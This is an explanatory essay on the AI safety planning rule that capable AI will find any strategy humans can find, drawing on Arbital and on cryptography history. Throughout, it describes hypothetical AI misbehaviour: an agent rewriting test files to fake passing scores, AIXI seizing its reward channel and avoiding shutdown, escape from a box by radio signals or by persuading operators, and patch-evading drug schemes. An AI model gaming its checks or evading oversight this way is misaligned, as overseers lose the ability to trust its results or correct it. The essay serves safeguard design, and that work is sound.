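# Assuming that a superhuman AI will find every strategy humans can find

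## What the rule says and what it does not say

In AI safety, people who design safeguards often assume, pessimistically, that an AI much more capable than they are will find every weakness in a safeguard that they can find themselves. As a planning rule, this means that safety should not depend on the AI missing a strategy that people can identify. A strategy here is any plan, exploit or loophole that could get the AI more of whatever it is optimising for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made much of the early argument for the rule. Researchers still disagree about how far it should govern the design of real systems.

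Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair software and scores each repair with automated tests. An engineer notices that the agent's account can edit the test files, so the agent could get a perfect score by rewriting the tests and leaving the program broken. Fixing the permissions would take the team a week. The agent has never touched the files, and the team leaves the permissions as they are because it thinks the agent probably won't notice. The planning rule allows the team to keep believing that the agent is unlikely to notice, but not to rely on that to keep the scores accurate.

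The closest early statement of the rule is in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) between 2015 and 2017. He argued there that designers should not treat their guesses about which facts an advanced agent cannot work out, or which options it cannot have, as "load-bearing premises of an agent's safety". If a load-bearing premise is false, the whole safety plan fails. He compared such a plan to a rocket whose code would crash and blow up the engines if four planets aligned. NASA would call this a major bug and would not keep the code, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

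The test in that page's title is stricter than the planning rule. An AI passes only if it would stay harmless, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome at will. Suppose a safeguard opens only with a long random key that nobody knows a practical way to recover. Relying on this safeguard does not break the planning rule, but it fails the omnipotence test if the key is all that holds the agent back, since an all-knowing agent would know it. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, made a similar demand about power, that a design should not depend on the AI "not being too powerful". Designers can check this by asking what would happen if the system actually maximised what it is optimising for.

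### Instrumental efficiency

The assumption about the AI has a more exact form. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to some observer and within some domain, when the strategy it chooses always does at least as well by the agent's own preferences as the best strategy the observer can think of. With humanity as the observer, this becomes an inequality:

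E[U | a*] ≥ max { E[U | s] : s in H }

U is the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it suits the agent. a* is the strategy the agent chooses. H is the set of strategies that are feasible in the domain and that people can describe, and E[U | s] is the expected value of U if the agent follows strategy s. Describing a strategy here means more than naming it. "Enter the correct key" belongs in H only if somebody can also say how to get the key.

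Whether a chess program counts as efficient depends on who is judging its moves. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should treat a strong program as efficient and conclude that a move that looks bad is better than it looks. When Yudkowsky was writing, a grandmaster with hours to study the same position could still reasonably suspect a real mistake.

The same page puts the definition to work in a short inference about a paperclip maximizer, a stock hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone predicts that the AI will follow strategy X, which would yield M paperclips. Somebody else thinks of a strategy Y that would yield N, and N is larger than M. If the AI is efficient, whatever it chooses does at least as well as Y. Should it choose X anyway, then X must do at least as well as Y, and at least one of the two estimates was wrong. Three possibilities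 remain:

- the AI does not follow X;
- it follows X, and Y is worse than it looked;
- it follows X, and X is better than it looked.

None of this means that the AI follows Y, because it may have found some Z that is better than both. In debate, Yudkowsky recommended a shorthand that leaves out the last two possibilities: the AI wouldn't do X, because Y would get it more paperclips.

The dropped possibilities matter for a safety plan. Suppose the engineers at the software company expect an honest repair to pass 80 percent of the tests and an edit to the files to pass them all, but the agent leaves the files alone. It may not have noticed that it could edit them. It may also have learned that a nightly check voids the score of any run with altered tests, which makes editing worse than the engineers thought, or it may be good enough to pass every test honestly, which makes the honest repair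 better. The clean record is consistent with all three explanations, so the team can learn little from it about what the agent would do with the nightly check switched off.

Efficiency also falls far short of omniscience. Nobody should expect a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at every cognitive task, to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But people should not be able to predict that it will overestimate the number by 10 percent, because the AI could follow the same reasoning and correct the error. Arbital calls this counterpart for beliefs "epistemic efficiency" and compares it to prices in heavily traded markets, which can be wrong but not in a direction that traders can reliably predict.

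Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates the rule's limit with a device that looks ahead to how many paperclips each possible output would produce, then emits the best one. Such a device would recover a 4,096-bit encryption key at once, because the right key is the output that works. An efficient agent might be unable to do that, since the inequality compares it only with people, who can't do it either. An efficient agent can therefore fail or lose, but never by passing over a better option that people could have pointed out.

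### What people can find and what the agent can find

Some strategies may be findable by both people and the agent, some only by people, and some only by the agent. The team that leaves its test files open is betting that people can find the hole but the agent can't.

The view that this is a bad bet can rest on either of two claims. The inclusion claim is that the agent finds every strategy that people can find, so that H lies inside A. The dominance claim is that for each strategy people can find, the agent finds either that strategy or another that serves the agent at least as well. Inclusion implies dominance, but not the reverse. For example, an agent that doesn't realize it can edit the test files might still get a perfect score through a bug in the program that counts the results.

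Read literally, the definition of efficiency implies only dominance and the ability to pick the better strategy once the agent has found it. Arbital adds that the agent's search must be at least as wide as a human's, so that it can reach any useful idea people can, which is inclusion. The word "always" in the definition connects the two. Suppose the agent has a blind spot for file permissions. As long as some other strategy scores just as well, the blind spot doesn't lower the agent's score and the inequality holds. But if the engineers block the other strategies until editing the tests is the best one left, the agent will miss it and score below the best strategy people can describe, so it was never efficient across all the situations it might meet. An agent that is efficient in every situation can therefore find any human strategy when that strategy is the best available, but it need not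 consider the strategy when a better one is available.

For the software team, inclusion would mean that the agent can find this very hole, whereas dominance means only that it can score at least as well as it would by exploiting the hole. That score may have nothing to do with harm. An agent that can write a correct repair every time can match the exploit's score without hurting anybody. But an agent without that ability may find a more harmful exploit than the one the engineers had in mind, even if they close the hole they know about.

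Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists what would follow if an AI were efficient relative to the whole of human civilisation. It would "deploy at least any tactic a human can think of" and "anticipate any tactic a human has thought of", including countermeasures as well as attacks. It would see the logic of convergent instrumental strategies (steps that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown) wherever people can see it. It would also find any "humanly visible weird alternative to some hoped-for logic of cooperation". For example, designers might expect an AI to deal fairly with people because it benefits from trade. If somebody can think of an odd arrangement that would benefit the AI more, the AI can think of it too.

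"Deploy" in that list can only mean that the tactic is available to the AI. Efficiency describes how well an agent serves its own preferences, so an agent that gains nothing from altering tests has no reason to alter them, even if it sees that it could. A forecast of harm therefore requires both that the agent finds the strategy and that the strategy scores well by the agent's goals. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives a case where the second condition clearly holds. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing control of the reward channel from its programmers. As Hutter defined it, AIXI prefers to do this as soon as it sees the opportunity, so only ignorance or inability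 would stop it.

### Finding one hole and finding none

Under the planning rule, finding a hole in a measure is more conclusive than failing to find one. A measure is safe only if it holds against every harmful strategy in A, the set the agent searches. If people find one strategy that defeats the measure, the plan can no longer rely on it. If they look hard and find none, they have learned only that the measure holds against the strategies they can think of, which make up H. Their failed search would prove the measure safe only if it covered every harmful strategy in A.

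People usually won't find every strategy a superhuman AI can, for a reason described in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their own minds. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2022) writes, "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't". Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but an agent less competent than people overall can also surprise them by searching a region they handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things fit this description. Treating a known hole as fatal therefore assumes that the agent can match people at finding it, while distrusting a human search that found no holes requires only that the agent searches differently.

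How much to distrust a search that turned up nothing depends on the domain. People can work through every line of play in tic-tac-toe, so even a perfect player can't surprise them. A rich domain, in Arbital's sense, is one in which more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Some hard problems are not rich. If only one solution is better than the rest and no feasible search can find it, a very capable agent may do no better than a person. Small domains tend to be connected to larger ones, however. A tic-tac-toe program runs on physical hardware, and if it used its transistors as a radio and paid a bystander to punch its opponent, it would be acting outside the game. A team that claims to have listed every strategy is also claiming that the agent will stay inside the domain the list covers.

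In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because air conditioners depend on physical facts that nobody knew then.

Awkwardly for the argument, no one can give an advance example of a strategy that lies in A alone. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* suggests two unexpected ways an AI cut off from the internet might get out: it could modulate its memory accesses so that the hardware gives off mobile-phone signals, or it could talk its operators into releasing it. The page concedes in a parenthesis that neither is really unexpected, since any strategy that someone writes down is one that people consider. A sceptic who asks how the AI would beat a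 safeguard will therefore hear only members of H, and may have a good answer to each without addressing the rest of A. That makes this half of the asymmetry hard to rebut, but it also leaves planners with no estimate of how many such strategies exist or how likely a particular agent is to find one.

### A claim about agents and a rule for planners

The claim that an AI will find every strategy humans can find is a factual one, and it may be false of a given system. Yudkowsky wrote that instrumentally efficient agents were unknown outside very limited domains. Powerful agents are not always efficient. Arbital points out that a corporation's share price often jumps when it finally corrects a mistake that many people in the market had recognised for years. Highly skilled agents can also be inefficient. According to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an AI might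 play a game far better than any human master, and shock the masters with its play, while still making some moves that they can see are wrong. The same page calls efficiency "fully sufficient" for seeing any opportunity that a human sees. An AI at the level of exceptionally competent humans will probably see it too, but might not.

One reader of the efficiency page offered a short proof that any superintelligence would be efficient. If people could predict some error in its judgement, the superintelligence could predict it too, because it is better than people at predicting errors. It would not knowingly keep a bias, so no such error can exist. The proof assumes that the AI beats people at every prediction, including predictions about its own mistakes, which is most of what it is meant to prove. Another commenter objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting conclusions but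 necessary for almost none of them. Yudkowsky granted in reply that the property is "often overpowered as an assumption". The agent at the software company, for example, only needs to list the permissions on a folder to find the hole, which takes no superhuman ability.

The planning rule can be sound even if the factual claim is doubtful. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argued that people conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. He reported a proposal by the researcher Mary Phuong to sort these reasons under two questions: when should we believe that things will go badly because they actually will, and when should we focus on the cases where they do, however likely those cases are? The software team faces the second question. It has to weigh a week's work against the damage from a corrupted set of scores, and it can decide to do the work even if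 it thinks the agent would probably have missed the hole.

Some people who reject much of Yudkowsky's wider picture accept this rule. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who often argued with him in Arbital's comment threads, called it "intuitive and pretty defensible" to "conservatively assume that your maximizers might maximize really well". He thought it considerably more speculative to assume that any impressive product of machine learning might be a malicious superintelligence, and he asked for the two assumptions to be kept separate in a comment on Arbital's page about the safety mindset. A planner can follow the rule without believing that the system is an enemy.

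Not every project manages to follow the rule. Garrabrant acknowledged that developers may end up relying on systems that would not stay safe if they were more powerful, and asked that they at least realise they are doing so. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* recommends that anyone who answers an objection to a safety plan with "that will be fine, because of Y" should mark Y as something the plan depends on, so that others can dispute it. If the software team cannot spare the week, it can at least state in its plan that the scores are meaningful only as long as the agent does not discover that it can edit the tests.

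## The case for the rule from computer security

Cryptographers had a version of the planning rule long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, surveyed the ciphers available to the French army and found most of them weak. He described a coded dispatch that a military attaché sent to the war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war. The head of the cipher office was away and the minister did not know the key, so the minister asked a staff officer to try reading the dispatch without it. The officer deciphered it in a few hours.

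In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which made him famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an army can lose it to the enemy without harm. He meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key, which is the word or number that correspondents agree on and can change. An army has to give this material to many people, and even if none of them is corrupt, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement where one of them fights. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in military schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

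A key is a better thing to keep secret than a machine's design, partly because it is easier to replace. If the enemy captures a key, the correspondents can agree on a new one, but if the enemy learns how the machine works, the army needs a new machine. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key, and Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends this to any security system, arguing that every secret is a point where the system can fail, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to change. But Kerckhoffs warned against relying too much on new keys during the upheavals of a long campaign.

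Designers can also calculate how hard a key is to guess. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since designers must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He added that if codebreakers don't know which system they face, their doubt can count as part of the key.

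Shannon's answer shows that hiding the mechanism may add little security. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. If a codebreaker thinks a message is equally likely to use any of three types of cipher, not knowing the type adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Shannon thought that even the inventor of an entirely new system, to which the enemy can't assign any probability, must expect the enemy to learn it.

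The software team's open test files are a secret of the weaker kind. The team could calculate the agent's odds of guessing a random key, but nobody can calculate the odds that the agent will check a folder's permissions. Once the agent has checked, the team can only change the permissions, which is the work it was trying to put off.

Outside cryptography, designers can rarely follow Kerckhoffs's principle fully. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) explained that ciphers are unusual because their mathematics lets a designer confine everything secret to a key. Airline security has dozens of secrets, including the design of the cockpit door and the settings of the bomb-sniffing equipment, and exposing any one of them could break the system. Schneier advised keeping as few secrets as possible and accepting that those that remain make the system fragile.

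Secrets about mechanisms can also last a long time. *Internet Shield* (Schneier 2003) describes a flaw in the master-key systems that office buildings use. Anyone with a key to one office, and access to its lock, can make a key that opens every office. Locksmiths knew this for more than a century before an AT&T researcher published it. Some people complained that publication only helped burglars, which may have been true in the short term. But the locksmiths could not know how many people had already worked out the flaw for themselves.

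### Ciphers that their authors cannot break

Designers are poor judges of their own work. In *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) told amateurs who wanted experts to review their designs that anyone can create a cipher that he himself can't break. He saw about two amateur designs a week and thought there was only a slim chance that any of them was secure. One amateur kept bringing a cipher to a friend of Schneier's. Each time the friend broke it, the amateur fixed it and brought it back. The friend finally laid three envelopes on the table, said that each contained an attack on the latest version, and let the amateur open one. The friend told him not to return until he had found the other two attacks himself, and the amateur never came back.

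Even talented people make this mistake. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme in college that he believed no government could crack. Years afterwards he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking. Arbital explains such cases as a failure to take the attacker's point of view. The designer pictures someone who sees a page of random-looking symbols and gives up, rather than someone who badly wants to read the message and will keep trying until they can.

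Cryptographers test a design by letting other people attack it for years. Schneier and his colleagues spent more than 1,000 hours analysing their own cipher, Twofish, and he credited its strength to the analysis rather than the design. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) drew the same lesson from the history of cryptography, in which open discussion of a cipher has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that its designers had not thought of.

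The habit of looking for such weaknesses is called the security mindset. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) illustrates it with SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier heard of it, he thought it would be a better idea to paint the liquid on somebody else's valuables and call the police. He wrote that engineers mostly think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

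Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, defended the distinction, saying that engineers usually consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood softening the ground under a building, while security professionals consider somebody deliberately gaming the system. He added that unintelligent failures are often far more common, which is a reason to listen to the engineer first.

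### One design against every attack

Cahalan's distinction corresponds to a difference in logical form. Arbital sets it out with bridges and ciphers:

- Bridge: there is a design d such that d stands.
- Cipher: there is a design d such that, for every attack a that an opponent can reach, a fails against d.

A bridge builder can search through designs until one stands up to every load in the specification. A cipher designer has to find a design and also establish that it resists every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Attackers search for the weak points in a cipher, whereas gusts of wind aren't aimed at the weak points in a bridge.

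Shannon gave the cipher designer's problem a mathematical form. Let W(d, a) be the average work needed to break design d by method a. The designer wants

max over d of [ min over a of W(d, a) ]

that is, the design whose easiest break is as hard as possible. He compared this to a game with two moves. The designer chooses a system, and then the codebreaker, knowing the choice, picks a method. Because the codebreaker moves second, a design is only as good as its response to the method that suits it worst. Checking the standard methods is not enough, Shannon wrote, since "no method whatever" may break the system easily. He thought many ciphers had failed in just this way: their designers made them resist every known method, and codebreakers then invented new ones. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, blamed the same negative requirement for the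 difficulty of securing computers, where a system has to prevent all unauthorised actions.

Making a system more complicated does not reliably make it more secure, because a change that makes one method of attack harder can make another easier. The German Enigma machine scrambled each letter by passing it through a series of wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector, which sent every letter back through the wheels for a second scrambling. The reflector also guaranteed that the machine would never encrypt a letter as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful.

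### A password that leaks through time

Arbital describes an invented case in which a builder does almost everything right. He writes a program that performs a dangerous action only if it receives a password. The program replies "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to anything else. He proves mathematically that it can't act without the password or send any other reply. He checks the chip's transistors under a microscope, puts the machine in a fortress behind a door with twelve locks, and rigs the walls with explosives. The password has 20 random characters, and the one person who knows it has bodyguards day and night. The machine's only connection to the outside world is a network cable.

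A cryptographer tells the builder that the password will probably be easy to extract. The program compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. If the password begins with "b", a guess that begins with "a" fails at the first comparison, but a guess that begins with "b" goes on to at least a second, so its "Nope" arrives very slightly later. The attacker sends many guesses for each possible first character, averages the response times, and keeps the character with the slowest replies, then repeats this for each later character. The builder objects that network delays would hide such a small difference, but the program doesn't limit the number of guesses, so the attacker can send a million and average out the delays.

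With 95 characters on the keyboard, there are 95²⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁹, possible 20-character passwords. An attacker who can test one position at a time has to compare at most 20 × 95, or 1,900, beginnings, though he may have to time each one thousands of times. In 1949, Shannon had called the possibility of solving for a key piece by piece the crucial weakness of most ciphers. He calculated that a machine testing one whole key every microsecond would need trillions of years to break even a simple substitution cipher, but that 88 tests would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining keys.

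The builder's proof is correct, but it covers only what the program replies, not when it replies. To fix this, he has to make the program take the same time to reject every wrong guess. The cryptographer also scolds him for storing the password as plain text, when standard practice is to store only a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. The builder answers that nobody can get into the room to read the file. The cryptographer uses the same reasoning as the planning rule and says the builder should scramble the password anyway, without asking whether anyone could get in.

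Older Unix servers ran a slow password check only when a login name was valid, so attackers could find valid names by timing the replies. In 2003 researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on web servers with encrypted connections. Human experts found these attacks and could explain them to the builders. These cases support assuming that a capable attacker can find what experts can find, but they don't directly show what an attacker far beyond human ability would find.

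Arbital goes further, arguing that it takes a huge effort by the whole security industry to force a major government to send a burglar instead of reading files over the internet. If somebody asked a security professional for an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, the right answer would be "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Yudkowsky concluded that designers should above all avoid building an AI that looks for ways around their safeguards.

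### From attackers to optimisers

Kerckhoffs and Shannon assumed an enemy. An AI that works as its designers hope isn't one, so the argument needs some other reason to expect the same kind of trouble. Arbital finds it in optimisation. Suppose a designer predicts that an AI maximising U will choose strategy s₁. She is claiming more than that s₁ is good for U. She is claiming that nothing else the AI can find is better:

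E[U | s] ≤ E[U | s₁] for every strategy s in A

A is again the set of strategies that the agent searches. This claim contains the same "for every" as the cipher designer's, but only because the AI picks the highest-scoring strategy, so it applies even if no one wishes the designer harm. If U differs anywhere from what she meant, and some strategy in A exploits the difference to score higher than s₁, the AI will choose that strategy, just as an attacker would choose the weakest point in a wall.

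AIXI, the reward-maximising agent whose flaw Nick Hay pointed out, is the standard illustration because its preferences follow from its definition. Suppose it receives a reward between 0 and 1 through its reward channel at each step, and doing what the programmers want earns 0.7 on average. If AIXI seizes the channel, it receives 1 at every step from then on. If it tries and fails, the programmers switch it off and it receives nothing. Over a long future, trying has the higher expected reward once the chance of success passes 70 percent. Below that figure, AIXI behaves exactly as the programmers hoped, but they are safe only while the chance stays that low.

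Hutter had pictured AIXI working as intended, and Hay pictured how it could go wrong. Because AIXI has a full mathematical definition, nobody could answer Hay by saying that the design meant something else. That reply is always available for proposals in ordinary language, which Arbital gives as a reason to state safety proposals formally. But AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and the case establishes only what an agent prefers if it really does maximise a reward signal. Whether ordinary training produces such an agent, or anything like an adversary, is a separate dispute.

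### Why designers stop searching too early

If designers reliably found the highest-scoring strategy themselves, they could simply choose a better U. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes what happens when they don't. The designer looks through the strategies she can think of, finds that s₁ scores highest on U, and also finds that s₁ is good by her own values V. But A contains a strategy s₀ that she never considered, with

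E[U | s₀] > E[U | s₁] and E[V | s₀] < E[V | s₁]

The main example is a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber, director of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave at the Singularity Summit in 2009. He proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be to maximise its gains in compressing sensory data. Compressing data means finding a pattern that lets one describe it in fewer bits, as a law of planetary motion can replace a long table of positions. He expected the goal to motivate science and art, since both involve discovering new patterns.

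During questions, Yudkowsky suggested another way to score well. The AI could build a device that picks a random 256-digit key, encrypts a string of a million zeros, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. Before the key appears, the encrypted string looks random and the AI can't compress it. Afterwards the AI can describe it as a million zeros encrypted with that key, which takes a few hundred bits plus a description of the cipher. The AI has gained almost a million bits, and the device can start again with a new key. Scientific discoveries come much more slowly. If a rule banned encrypted zeros, the AI could still use a similar trick, the nearest unblocked strategy.

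Science and art improve compression compared with doing nothing, so Schmidhuber was right that his goal would favour them to some extent. His mistake, on this account, was to stop looking for other strategies once he had found these. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers several guesses about why people do this. One is that people search for plans they would like. A person trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite, and for human purposes has no reason to. Another is that people tend to skip options that break the usual patterns of experience. Most problems don't have solutions involving vast numbers of microscopic objects, so someone who wants an AI to produce smiles thinks of making people happy and not of covering the galaxy in tiny smiling faces.

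Others make a logical mistake when they conclude that the AI will follow a plan because it would help with the goal, without asking whether another plan would help more. They may be imagining an agent that treats the goal as a hobby and is content to achieve a moderate amount. They often resist when somebody points out a plan that scores better. Arbital compares this to an employee who asks for a raise and argues that it will help the project. People are practised at presenting what they want as the best way to serve somebody else's goal, so a rival plan feels like an opponent's argument and they look for faults in it.

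The same page raises an obvious objection to the first guess. If people could search only for plans they like, chess players couldn't look for their opponents' best moves. Arbital replies that people can do this by deliberately taking the opponent's side, but may forget to when they feel warmly towards the AI. Even when they remember, they may think only of motives they recognise from other people, such as hatred or a desire to win.

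The evidence for all this is thin. Arbital names Schmidhuber's talk and two published versions of the smiling-faces proposal, and mentions other cases from informal discussion. These are the critics' own examples, and the account of the 2009 exchange includes no reply from Schmidhuber. The explanations are openly speculative. Still, the cases show that serious researchers have proposed goals without noticing a strategy that a critic could describe within minutes. Arbital does not spell out how this bears on the planning rule. If designers tend to overlook strange and unpleasant strategies, the ones they do notice are probably among the easier ones to find, so a plan that relies on an AI missing them assumes that the AI will search worse than people who were hardly searching.

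### Planning for unlimited power

Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test* takes the security argument to its limit. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy had the machine but not the key, whereas the test assumes that the AI has unlimited power and that nothing is kept secret from it.

His comparison with the rocket that explodes when four planets align gives a reason for strictness that, unlike the one in cryptography, does not involve an adversary. NASA would fix the code because a crash under any conditions means that the program handles some general case wrongly, and because a launch has to work the first time. OpenBSD's developers, who are building an operating system for security, treat every crash as a security flaw for similar reasons. Arbital concedes that such standards would waste resources on a word processor that nobody relies on for anything critical. They suit space probes and the control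 rods of nuclear reactors, though even there they sometimes fail to prevent disaster.

A small flaw may also matter for reasons its designers never considered. Companies used to send automatic emails from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies would vanish. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some with bank statements and others with information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have worked out in advance which messages might go astray, but avoiding an address they didn't control would have protected them even if they hadn't thought of a single example.

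Designers can use the test to change designs as well as judge them. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. This plan depends on no gain coming faster than they can react. Arbital instead proposes an AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until somebody has approved their use. Similarly, designers can have the AI choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than from everything not on a list of forbidden plans. If the AI suddenly gains many new options, the forbidden list won't cover them, but the approved set will stay the same. Yudkowsky also wanted designers to treat it as a bug if the AI ever searches for a way around a safety measure, even when they are confident that the search will find nothing.

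Paul Christiano questioned how far this should go. Many AI systems might work together, or one system might consist of many parts that check one another. He thought it would be nice if the whole stayed safe even when one part became omniscient and the rest did not, but that this was a very ambitious goal. He did not expect large gaps in power to open up without the other AI systems noticing, so he thought the value of planning for such gaps depended on how likely they were. He also anticipated the reply that a design that fails at some large gap can't be trusted at a smaller one, but he found it unconvincing when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

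Yudkowsky answered that such a design is bad if it becomes unsafe whenever part A gets too far ahead of part B. He said the designers should have made the system detect the gap and then limit A or shut itself down, and he asked Christiano what would keep the system safe otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, never safe.

The two men were therefore answering different questions, but both answers depend on an assumption about power. Christiano's plan requires the gap to stay below some known size, while Yudkowsky's requires a detector that A can't fool, even when A is well ahead of the part that runs it, and that triggers the shutdown before A can interfere. Yudkowsky's plan has the advantage when the gap opens gradually, because the system can stop while its checks still work. If A could leap ahead in a single step, designers following his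 plan would need some bound on the size of the leap, which is the kind of estimate Christiano was prepared to make.

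## Why forbidding bad strategies one at a time is said to fail

When people notice a loophole that an AI could exploit, they usually close it. The software team could forbid its agent to edit the test files and penalise any run in which it does. But the agent is still optimising for a high score, so if another shortcut scores better than an honest repair, the team has only changed which shortcut scores highest.

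Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this as a predictable pattern. Designers write a patch, a penalty or prohibition that excludes one bad behaviour they have seen or foreseen, and the AI moves to the most similar behaviour that the patch doesn't cover. It happens in five steps:

1. The AI has a utility function U₁ and can find a set of strategies A₁. It settles on X₁, the strategy in A₁ with the highest U₁.
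2. People see that X₁ is bad. They define a forbidden category P₁ that contains it and subtract a penalty c from everything in the category. The new utility function U₂(s) equals U₁(s) − c if s is in P₁, and U₁(s) otherwise.
3. The AI settles on the best strategy outside P₁, which seems acceptable.
4. The AI becomes more capable, and the set of strategies it can find grows from A₁ to A₂.
5. A₂ contains X₂, which is similar enough to X₁ to score nearly as well but lies just outside P₁. The AI settles on X₂, and people need a second patch.

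Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it learns more, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that by 100 units. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers researching a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do so, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Once the programmers penalise persuasion too, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Later it becomes capable enough to stop them from editing it, and notices that it could alter human brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates.

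The penalties don't help for long. Suppose the AI values chores at 10, heroin at 90 and cocaine at 88. The penalty lowers heroin to −10, so chores score highest until the AI thinks of cocaine. Raising the penalty on heroin to a million would change nothing, because the AI already avoids heroin. The AI tends to switch to a similar strategy because similar strategies usually share whatever made the old one score well, in this case a chemical effect on the brain.

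Good behaviour after a patch does not show that the patch solved the whole problem, because a patch that covers only what the AI has thought of so far would produce the same behaviour for a while. The story also assumes, generously, that the programmers see each plan before the AI carries it out. Arbital grants that the story might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, never deceived them and always let them edit its goals, but those features would then be keeping people safe, rather than the list of penalties.

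### What a long list of patches leaves open

Suppose 60 bad strategies would each score higher than the behaviour the designers want, and the designers' patches cover each one with probability 0.95. If the 60 chances are independent, the probability that the patches cover all of them is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 5 percent. On average three strategies stay open, and the agent needs only one. For a 95 percent chance of covering all 60, the designers would have to cover each one with a probability of about 0.9991.

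The 5 percent chance that no gap exists depends on the assumption that each strategy is missed independently of the others. If a single broad category either catches all 60 strategies or misses them all, the chance of complete coverage is 95 percent. If every possible set of patches misses exactly three, the chance is zero, although each strategy still has a 95 percent chance of being covered. Real designers probably fall somewhere in between, since defining one concept too narrowly will cause several misses at once. Even if a gap exists, the agent may not find it. If it tended to overlook the same strategies as the designers, it would leave many gaps unused.

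Arbital argues that an instruction such as "make people happy, but not in some weird way that nobody would want" sounds simple only because human minds already sort outcomes this way. Similarly, "poisonous" is one word, but a chemist would find the boundary of the set of poisonous molecules very complicated to describe. An AI that fully shared the human concept of a bad outcome could follow this one instruction and would need no list of forbidden strategies. An AI without that concept would need examples covering every respect in which an outcome can be bad, and people are unlikely to supply enough of them.

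An entry on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI and rationality, calls a problem "patch-resistant" if the simple solutions people propose mostly recreate it somewhere else. The label depends on what people currently know how to do, so someone can call this problem patch-resistant and still believe that an AI with a complete grasp of human values wouldn't have it, as long as nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

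### When patching works

Arbital predicts the pattern only under three conditions:

- The AI searches for strategies that meet some criterion, so that when people block one strategy the search can arrive at another that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is rich, and people can't be sure that they have described every strategy similar to the forbidden one.
- The AI has no exact specification of what people value in that domain.

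Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition. Suppose designers want to stop a program from playing in the centre. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two, so the designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent. One prohibition is enough, and will remain enough as the program improves, provided that the program acts only within the game.

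Chess is rich, but it doesn't meet the third condition. People can't list all the good moves, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a strong program's definition of winning. A very poor program might still show the pattern. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason, and its programmer forbade that, it might start moving the queen to the left edge.

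Training a language model can resemble chess in this respect if the trainers can recognise real success. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model had learned to exploit a loophole in its scoring, and a flat penalty for each detected exploit let its true performance recover and keep improving. That remedy requires knowing the true reward, or at least whether the model cheated. The software team doesn't have this information. It uses the tests because it can't check every repair by other means.

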